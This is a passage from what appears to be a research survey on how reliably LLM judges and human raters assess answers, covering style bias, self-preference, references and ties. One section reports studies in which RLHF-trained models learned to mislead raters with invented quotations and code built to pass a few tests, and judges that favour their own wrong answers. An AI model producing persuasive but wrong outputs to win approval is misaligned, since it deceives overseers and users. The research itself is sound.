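| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | +53.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |

RM-Mistral-7B and SOLAR are about equally accurate when the styles match, but RM-Mistral-7B strongly favours the richer style and SOLAR slightly favours the plainer one. Their averages over the whole grid, 63.5% and 64.8%, don't show this difference. Skywork has the highest accuracy of the four, yet it is right less than half the time when the incorrect answer has the richer style. Without any style preference, it could be expected to reach about 75% in every cell. Correcting the remaining errors would require a more knowledgeable judge.

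The style preference is partly a preference for content. Liu and colleagues made the short versions by summarising the long ones, and for the chat prompts the short answers average 40 tokens while the detailed ones average more than 350. A reward model may reasonably score the longer answer higher for some of what the summary leaves out. The grid also varies only length and formatting, so it cannot replace a test that compares assertive and hedged wording. Overall scores can mask poor results in individual subjects. Above the diagonal, Skywork was right only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

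A separate correctness score does not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep length out of the correctness score. But in mathematics and programming, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The separate score worked only for the safety prompts, where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied.

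### Preferences among equally correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for reward models, includes a subset that tests whether a judge has arbitrary preferences among right answers. A test in which one answer is always wrong cannot measure this. Prompts in the subset, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

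Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "violet" 3.8 and "brown" 1.0. The correct answers are 0.2 apart and the incorrect one is at least 2.8 below them, so the model passes. If it gives "red" 4.0, "violet" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5, the order is still right, but the gap between the two correct answers (2.0) is larger than the gap between "violet" and the incorrect answer (0.5). Training on those scores would teach a language model to answer "red".

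Comparing gaps matters because a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. A judge that returns verdicts instead of scores needs a different check. If it can declare a tie, it should declare one between "red" and "violet". If it has to pick one, the evaluator can only look for a pattern, such as the judge picking "red" in both orders every time.

### Whether good solvers make good judges

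Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs, to find out whether judges fail on the questions they cannot answer. The two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Judging was therefore not much easier than solving, even though every pair contained a right answer.

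The match was looser within subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the programming pairs correctly, and the other three models also wrote code better than they judged it. In mathematics, all four judged better than they solved. A model's test scores are therefore a useful first filter when choosing a judge, but an evaluator who needs a judge of code should test how well the model judges code.

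*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between solving and judging across 11 open-weight models. Each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models and was scored on the pairs with exactly one correct answer. The correlation between solving and judging was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming.

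Part of this correlation comes from the design, because a judge that always chose its own answer would be right whenever that answer was correct, which happens more often for a strong model. The JudgeBench comparison mostly avoids this problem, since three of its four judges assessed another model's answers, but four models are a small sample.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had judges decide whether both, only one, or neither of two answers to a mathematics problem were correct. The judges were most reliable when both answers were correct, with over 95% accuracy for the best four, and had most trouble recognising that both were wrong. When exactly one answer was correct, accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the generally stronger model had written it, but was often below 20% if the weaker model had.

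Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the writing. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers on word choice and on patterns of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. These predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts without evaluating the mathematics. But word choice also reflects content, and a classifier can predict a verdict from features that did not cause it.

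Another plausible explanation is that the judge chose the stronger model's wrong answers because it made the same mistakes itself. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and may be misleading in ways that also affect the judge. Some errors may also have been verdicts that both answers were correct, which would show that the judge was too lenient but not that it preferred the stronger model. Building each pair from one model's answers, as in JudgeBench, would remove much of the difference in style and help to separate these explanations.

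A judge that favours the stronger model can still rank models correctly, but its individual verdicts can't be relied on to identify the cases where a weaker model has the right answer.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers. A strong model's answers are often better, so this preference is sometimes justified. Chen and colleagues therefore separated legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is correct, from harmful self-preference, where the other answer is correct.

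Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. In mathematics pairs where only one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses itself in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 95 of its 99 choices of itself are correct.

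Stronger models were generally more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, although they were wrong less often. A judge can therefore have excellent average accuracy and still be nearly useless for detecting its own mistakes. The evaluator should report accuracy separately for the pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong.

These experiments used only tasks with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues expect the same pattern in open-ended work, though they did not test this. They expect it partly because such work often has checkable parts. Judging a persuasive essay, for example, also means checking its facts and logic.

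In legal research, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that judges showed no leniency towards models from their own provider, on the evidence that each judge agreed least with human experts on those models' answers. Settling the question would require the direction of the errors, since a judge can disagree with experts by being too generous or too harsh. Until such results exist for the task at hand, using a judge from a different provider than the models under comparison is an easy precaution.

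### What a reference answer adds

With a reference answer, a judge can check facts it could not verify alone. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that the judges accepted too many incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements.

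In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges at their default settings accepted 62% to 87% of all answers and 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. Lack of knowledge explained only some of the errors. One judge rejected correct answers more often when it could not answer the question itself, but between two thirds and four fifths of its mistaken rejections were on questions it could answer correctly.

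References also seem to reduce self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had a reference, and models judged accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. The judges were older models, but it still makes sense that a judge relies less on its own belief when it can compare an answer with a reference.

A reference can mislead a judge when a question has many good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Using several judges does not help, because they all see the same incomplete reference.

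The problem is worse for longer texts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. A good reference summary on its own was no more useful than no reference. Giving judges the original article improved their precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

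Judges need the source document to evaluate a text based on it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its passages did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault with it in any of three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them included a price range. The answer had seemed suitably cautious, and its wording could not have revealed the error.

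A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source document. Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more, balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) was 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it.

An evaluator who cannot provide reference answers for every prompt can still write them for a sample. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend judging such a sample with references before relying on the judge without them. If adding the references changes many verdicts, the judge is not ready to be used without them.

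### What written reasoning adds

Judges can also improve by working through a problem before giving a verdict. On the same JudgeBench pairs, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with other kinds of help, using three small Qwen 3 models. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has four billion parameters, on pairs shown in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers, so they may contain errors.

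| What the judge had | Difficult chat | Reasoning tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answers only | 60.1 | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| Written grading criteria | 68.9 | 78.5 | 95.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 85.7 | 90.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 78.8 | 96.1 | 87.7 |

Reasoning helped most where the judge could work out the answer, and it used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Written criteria worked better for safety, where the right verdict depends on a policthat the judge cannot derive by reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved on the reasoning tasks but stayed below 50% on difficult chat, so extra reasoning is not enough when the judge is too weak for the material.

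Reasoning also reduced harmful self-preference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step, and versions trained to reason at length did so least often. The relative reduction was larger in mathematics and programming than on factual questions. This fits the other results, since reasoning lets a judge find an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation but cannot supply a date the judge never learned.

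However, a judge can find an error and still give the wrong verdict. In two of the cases *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines, a model judge correctly named the key mistake in a student's solution but still scored the solution too high. The experts had insisted on the steps that the grading criteria required, while the judge was lenient towards a plausible approach. Evaluators should therefore read some of the judge's written reasoning alongside its verdicts. If the judge misses the error, they need to give it a reference or use a stronger model. If it names the error but overlooks it in the verdict, the grading instructions need to state how much such an error counts.

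## Human raters and confident wrong answers

People comparing two answers often cannot check them, and usually leave no written reasoning for the evaluator to read. They can then mistake assertive wording for evidence. The main experiments on this effect date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but the results still show in detail what human raters miss.

### Planted errors

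Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether judges notice mistakes by deliberately including them in answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six versions: one correct, three with factual errors of increasing severity, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammar mistakes. Each version had a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. Pairing the twelve answers to each question in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons.

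The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts", GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts saw only 200 of the pairs. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji did not choose them for their knowledge of the subjects. All judges could declare a tie.

The verdicts produced ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Elo uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. Ratings start at 1000, and a tie counts as half a win.

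| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The long correct answer's expected share of the points against a long answer with major errors was 59% when crowd workers judged, 83% when experts judged and 97% when GPT-4 judged. Crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one. GPT-4 penalised major errors, but it penalised bad grammar more, and it rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one.

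The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The crowd workers' ratings therefore probably reflect careless reading more than persuasive wording. Wu and Aji did not vary how persuasive the wording was.

### Errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertively answers were worded. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to some of the prompts. One version of the instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers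 in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd workers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive ones.

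The paired answers differed in content as well as tone, because the instruction changed both. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' rates are also rough, because the 300 answers were split among five kinds of instruction, with only about 60 for each.

Inattention is a weaker explanation here than in the planted-error experiment. In an earlier part of the study, when an answer belonged to a different prompt, workers gave it a lower score more than 97% of the time. But they had little time for research. They received £0.60 per pair checked and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on two answers.

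Separate groups rated the answers for assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation does not prove that tone raised the quality scores. The marked errors are stronger evidence, because tone does not change whether a claim is factually wrong.

### When a model learns to persuade

If raters approve persuasive wrong answers, training on their approval could teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human judgments.

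In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, and they could consult the story. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

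The table shows the percentage of wrong outputs that raters accepted. The story task used two reward models, one trained on verdicts about such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story, verdicts on arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Story, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

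The models' accuracy barely changed with training. In the first story condition, raters gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of all outputs after the model was trained, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The raters put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students tried but failed others.

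In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training causes this. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model received no story at all. The model could therefore still learn to sound right even though it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena condition with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

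In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend the design, arguing that many developers cut long inputs and that withholding the story imitates human raters who have no time to check it.

The criticism weakens the claim about RLHF more than the finding about raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and a flaw in the training does not change what the readers accepted. Experienced readers with three minutes and the source text accepted about two thirds of the wrong arguments, whatever made those arguments persuasive.

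### What people infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from an answer's wording whether it is correct. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer.

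Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This resembles accuracy in pairwise judgement, except that the two answers are to different questions. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in that internal confidence.

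In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Participants trusted the answers more when the stated confidence was higher. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use hedges well when the hedges are informative. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one.

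### Newer evidence

Human raters still make many errors when checking answers from more recent models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowd workers with web access checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. On average, they correctly classified 75.1% of the sentences as accurate or inaccurate. A model that searched the web reached 87.7%.

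People may also check an AI assistant's answers less when those answers are wrong. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants answered questions with an AI assistant's help. When the assistant was wrong, they rated their confidence in their own answers higher than when it was right (5.10 against 4.82) and spent less time on the question (63 seconds against 71). The wrong answers may have matched participants' intuitions, which would explain both differences.

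Outside experiments, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied conversations that users had shared from several chatbots. When a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users asked for support or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. Some users who did neither may have checked elsewhere without saying so.

None of these studies repeats Hosking and colleagues' assertiveness experiment with current models and subject experts, so it is unclear how large the effect of tone is today.

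### When it is reasonable to prefer a confident answer

Preferring the confident answer can be sensible. Suppose models A and B are each right on 60% of questions. A always sounds certain. B sounds certain on half the questions, where it is right 80% of the time, and hedges on the other half, where it is right 40% of the time. Assume also that A is equally accurate on both halves and that the models' errors are independent. When B hedges and only one of the two answers is right, the right answer is A's 69% of the time, so a rater who cannot check the facts should pick A.

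But this sensible rule produces an unfair ranking. If the rater picks A whenever B hedges and guesses otherwise, A wins 75% of all comparisons, although the two models are equally accurate. B loses because it admits its doubts, even though doing so makes its answers more useful to a reader. A user who has to act on one answer can reasonably choose the more confident one, but an evaluator needs the rater to provide information beyond what is already clear from the wording.

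The guess is also only as good as the link between wording and accuracy, which is often weak. The assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment contained more errors than the cautious ones. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the ratings totaled between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence is more closely linked to how firmly it holds to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

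*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task. An evaluator can validate it by comparing the accuracy of each model's assertive and hedged answers to questions with known answers. If the accuracy gap differs between models, raters who prefer confident answers will unfairly favour some models.

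### Choosing and briefing raters

Qualified raters usually do better, but a stated qualification is weak evidence of skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for student assistants recruited locally. The crowd platform's question about expertise may not have made clear that it meant expertise in linguistics.

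Crowd workers and experts differ in how they judge empathy as well as facts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups' ratings of empathic replies on 21 criteria. Agreement was low, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the criteria.

A short test therefore screens raters better than a questionnaire does. It can use the same control and conflict pairs as a test of a model judge, on the same kind of material as the evaluation.

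Taking the majority of several ratings improves accuracy, but only modestly when raters make the same errors. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and taking the majority raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters with 75.1% average accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that the same sentences misled many raters, and adding more raters does not correct errors that most of them share.

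The briefing should tell raters whether to judge correctness or overall quality, and how to treat a justified hedge. It should leave out who or what wrote each answer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming the source of an argument biased people's judgements of logical fallacies more than they biased language models' judgements.

### More time and better evidence

Raters in Wen and colleagues' story task had three minutes for texts of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The answer key came from three to five people who read without a time limit, so the questions were answerable. More time would probably have helped, but none of the experiments described here varied the limit. A simple test would be to give some raters longer on the same pairs and check whether their accuracy improves.

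More time helps raters only if they have something to check an answer against, and answers seldom provide it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot answers in their main sample appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. EMBER's human annotators showed that people can disregard hedging when they have a reference answer.

Where no reference exists, a model can search for evidence for raters, but it should not show them its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on the 280 sentences their fact-checking model was least confident about. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the model on 60.5%. Raters relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations helped them when the model was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

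In the best arrangement, the model judged the sentences it was confident about, and people judged the rest with the help of this evidence. This reached 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. As raters became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more suggestive forms of assistance made them worse. An evaluator who offers such help should therefore keep measuring whether it works.

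### Marking errors before stating a preference

Asking raters to look for errors before they score an answer changes what they reward. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, one group checked answers for errors and then gave an overall score, while another gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the marked errors more closely. The human-written reference texts, which had the most marked factual errors, ranked third of the five systems in the group that gave only a score, but last in the group that checked for errors.

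Some of the closer match is expected, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. The differences between the systems' average scores were also small. The experiment therefore shows that the order of the questions matters, but not that the new scores were more accurate. Raters also cannot account for errors they do not find, and crowd workers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

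Even careful readers find different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the faulty passages in the same texts. For the longer texts, their agreement was 0.20 when the passages had to match strictly and 0.34 under a more lenient rule, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. One reader's list of errors is therefore likely to be incomplete.

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model answers, addresses this in two rounds. First, native speakers mark each error, explain it and rate its severity. Two language models do the same, which can turn up errors the people missed. Human annotators then check every error that someone else or a model found. This takes far more work than collecting a single preference, so it suits a sample of pairs better than a large leaderboard.

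### Separate verdicts for each criterion

A single verdict doesn't show how a judge weighs accuracy against length or grammar, so Wu and Aji asked judges to compare each pair separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. They calculated a separate Elo rating for each criterion and called this the Multi-Elo Rating System. GPT-4 judged each criterion in a separate query.

The change corrected two clear mistakes in GPT-4's judgments. Against a long answer with several minor errors, the short correct answer had an expected score of only 35% under the single verdict, but 72% on accuracy alone. GPT-4 also stopped ranking bad grammar below major factual errors, giving them accuracy ratings of 1018 and 794, respectively. It had evidently detected many of the errors before but had given them too little weight.

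Wu and Aji (2025) confirm in the conference version that crowd workers showed no significant improvement. Even when asked about accuracy, these workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955. A separate question about accuracy cannot help raters who have not noticed the errors. The experts' accuracy ratings stayed close to their overall ratings, which suggests they had already put accuracy first.

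The three verdicts are not fully independent. GPT-4 rated the language of the long correct answer at 1415 and that of the long answer with major factual errors at 995, although neither contained planted language mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found the same effect in people, who rated answers to the wrong prompt as less factual despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A low opinion of one quality can therefore lower the ratings of others, and a favourable impression of an assertive answer could similarly raise its accuracy rating.

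An evaluator who needs a single ranking still has to combine the criteria. One option is to rank by accuracy first and use helpfulness and language only to break ties. This prevents better style from outweighing an error the judge has noticed, but makes the result depend on whether the judge's ties are justified.

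## Why weaker judges call answers equal

Ranking by accuracy first, and letting style break ties, works only if a tie means the two answers are equally accurate. But a judge may also call a tie because it cannot see the difference. If weaker judges see fewer differences, they should call more ties, and a high tie rate should be a warning sign of a weak judge. The evidence is mixed. Some weak judges call ties constantly and others almost never, and the tie rate also depends heavily on how the evaluator asks the question and records the reply.

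### Three kinds of tie

A tie is correct if the two answers are equally good on whatever the evaluator asked about. If both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, a judge comparing their accuracy should call them equal.

When competent judges disagree about which answer is better, it is unclear whether a weaker judge is wrong to call the answers equal. For example, two letters of condolence may differ in tone, and experienced editors may disagree about which is kinder. There is then no agreed verdict to check the tie against.

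A judge may wrongly call two answers equal after failing to notice that one is better. Suppose one of two short programs crashes when given an empty list. A judge who never considers that input may call the programs equal.

A tie shows a lack of competence only when the judge missed a difference between the answers, and an overall tie rate doesn't separate these ties from the others. Whether a rate is high also depends on the criterion. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 trained annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria. The annotators tied on 94.6% of the pairs for safety, 72.4% for truthfulness, 42.7% for relevance, 38.4% for naturalness and 13.8% for overall quality. Most of the prompts were harmless, so the two answers were usually equally safe. A judge that tied on 95% of the safety comparisons would be close to the annotators'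 rate, but a judge that tied that often on overall quality would have missed most of the differences they saw.

In at least 59% of the pairs, the annotators chose an overall winner even though they had called the answers equally truthful, so an overall verdict may have little to do with accuracy. They probably chose some of those winners for relevance and others for naturalness.

### Errors the judge cannot detect

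When a judge misses an error, that error doesn't affect its verdict. The verdict then depends on other differences in quality, style and position, and on noise. The judge calls a tie only if all of these are small too.

One question in the PRIMEAPE data is about the actor Chris Tucker's first film. The first answer names *House Party 3* (1994), while the second names *Friday*, then corrects itself and names *Panther*, both from 1995. The annotator looked it up, preferred the first answer on truthfulness and overall quality, and rated the two equal on everything else. A rater who did not look it up might have rated them equally truthful, or might have marked the second answer down for contradicting itself. If the wrong answer had been smoother, the same rater might have preferred it.

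A judge that misses an error may call two answers equal if they look alike, or prefer the wrong one if they don't. Wu and Aji's crowd workers showed both patterns. They rated short answers about equally accurate with or without major errors, but preferred long flawed answers to short correct ones.

### Caution and low effort

A judge may also detect a difference but treat its own impression as unreliable. Whether this leads to more ties depends on how the judge adjusts for that unreliability. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

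Suppose the quality differences between pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that differences smaller than 0.5 are too small to matter. A perfect judge would call 38% of the pairs equal. A real judge has only an impression, which is the true difference plus random noise. This example leaves out style and position effects.

One judge calls a tie whenever its raw impression of the difference is below 0.5 in either direction. Another applies the same threshold, but first shrinks its impression to allow for noise, multiplying it by 1 / (1 + noise²), where "noise" is the standard deviation of the error in the impression. This gives the best estimate of the true difference when both the differences and the errors follow bell curves. With noise of 0.5, the factor is 0.8. With noise of 2, it is 0.2, so an impression of 1.5 shrinks to 0.3 and the judge calls a tie.

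| How the judge decides | Noise | Ties | Better answer chosen, when it picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw impression | 0.5 | 35% | 95% |
| Raw impression | 2 | 18% | 67% |
| Discounted impression | 0.5 | 42% | 97% |
| Discounted impression | 2 | 74% | 79% |

As noise increases, the judge that trusts its raw impression ties less often, because its impressions spread out and fewer fall near zero. The judge that discounts its impression ties more often, because it needs a stronger impression to pick a winner (at least 2.5 when the noise is 2). At that noise level, both judges have the same impressions, but the first ties on 18% of the pairs and the second on 74%. The tie rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge can tell the answers apart. The last column is a better measure, since both judges pick the better answer much less often when their impressions are noisy.

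A rater who calls two answers equal may seem cautious but be making little effort. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how survey respondents settle for a good enough answer when they find a question difficult or lack the ability or motivation to answer it well, which he called satisficing. Such respondents may say "don't know" or give every item the same rating, and a rater can similarly avoid effort by calling a tie. But respondents may also take the first acceptable option or choose at random, and a rater who always picks the first answer never calls a tie. Krosnick was writing about questionnaires, so applying his account to pairwise judgement is an inference.

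People running an evaluation can discourage judges from calling a tie just to save effort. The PRIMEAPE annotators had to explain every verdict, including ties, in two or three sentences, so a tie saved them no work. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. They could also choose "I am not sure" instead of "tie", or reject a pair if they did not feel confident judging it or if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes. Mikhailov and colleagues did not test what happens without these rules, but a separate option for doubt at least lets an honest annotator report uncertainty without calling the answers equal.

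Instructions can also produce ties. If two answers differ mainly in style, a judge told to ignore style may have no basis for a preference.

### Scores that coincide

Some ties arise without any judge comparing the answers. If a judge scores each answer separately and the scores match, the evaluator records a tie. Judges often use only a few points on the scale, which makes ties more likely. A judge that gave only sevens, eights and nines, equally often and at random, would give two answers the same score a third of the time.

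*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared six model judges with people on 120 pairs of answers. Three of the judges were diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it word by word. The people could choose an answer or a tie. The judges gave each answer a separate score from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie. The people tied on 23% of the pairs and the judges on 22% to 42%. On other pairs, where the prompt asked for a winner and offered no tie, the same judges returned only 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts. The pairs were different, but a gap that large must come mainly from the format.

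The diffusion judges tied most often but agreed with people about as well as the three conventional judges did, so the extra ties did not coincide with lower ability. The agreement measure gives half credit when either the judge or the person calls a tie and the other picks a winner. It also corrects for chance, so a judge gains nothing just by tying often.

Even with finer scores, the evaluator still has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 list the facts that a good answer to each prompt should contain, about 12 or 13 on average, and check which of them each answer included. They called a tie when the two scores were within 0.07. With 12 equally weighted facts, one extra fact adds about 0.08, just enough to win. When they drew up the lists from the two answers without the web pages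 behind them, the lists were shorter and each fact counted for more, so they widened the margin to 0.1.

They tried margins from 0.05 to 0.15 and chose the one that, on pairs that people had called ties, split the verdicts most evenly between a win for either side and a tie. This is a reasonable method, but the tie rate then depends on the chosen margin as well as on the answers. An evaluator who uses such a margin should report how the results change with a different one.

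### Reversals recorded as ties

Evaluators who show a judge each pair in both orders often record a tie when the verdict reverses, although the judge may not have rated the answers equal in either order.

Imagine a judge that knows nothing about a pair and picks whichever answer comes first with probability p. It contradicts itself if it picks the first position both times, which has a probability of p², or the second position both times, which has a probability of (1 − p)². Its tie rate is therefore:

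p² + (1 − p)²

If the judge has no position bias, p is 0.5 and the tie rate is 50%. The tie rate rises to 58% when p is 0.7 and to 82% when p is 0.9. The judge with the 82% tie rate picked a winner every time, but an evaluator who saw only that rate might think it was extremely cautious. The evaluator could tell the difference by checking its accuracy on the other 18% of pairs, where it would be right only half the time.

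Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, used this rule to test four small open-weight models. The models compared two passages of text and chose the one more relevant to a search query, with no option to tie. Human assessors had already graded the passages, and every pair combined a better and a worse one, so every tie was an error unless the assessors' grades were wrong. The table shows the results for the 2019 set of queries. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives each judge's accuracy when it sees each pair only once. It adds half the ties to the pairs that the judge got right in both orders, because a reversal always consists of one right and one wrong verdict.

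| Judge | Ties | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy in a single showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 84.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

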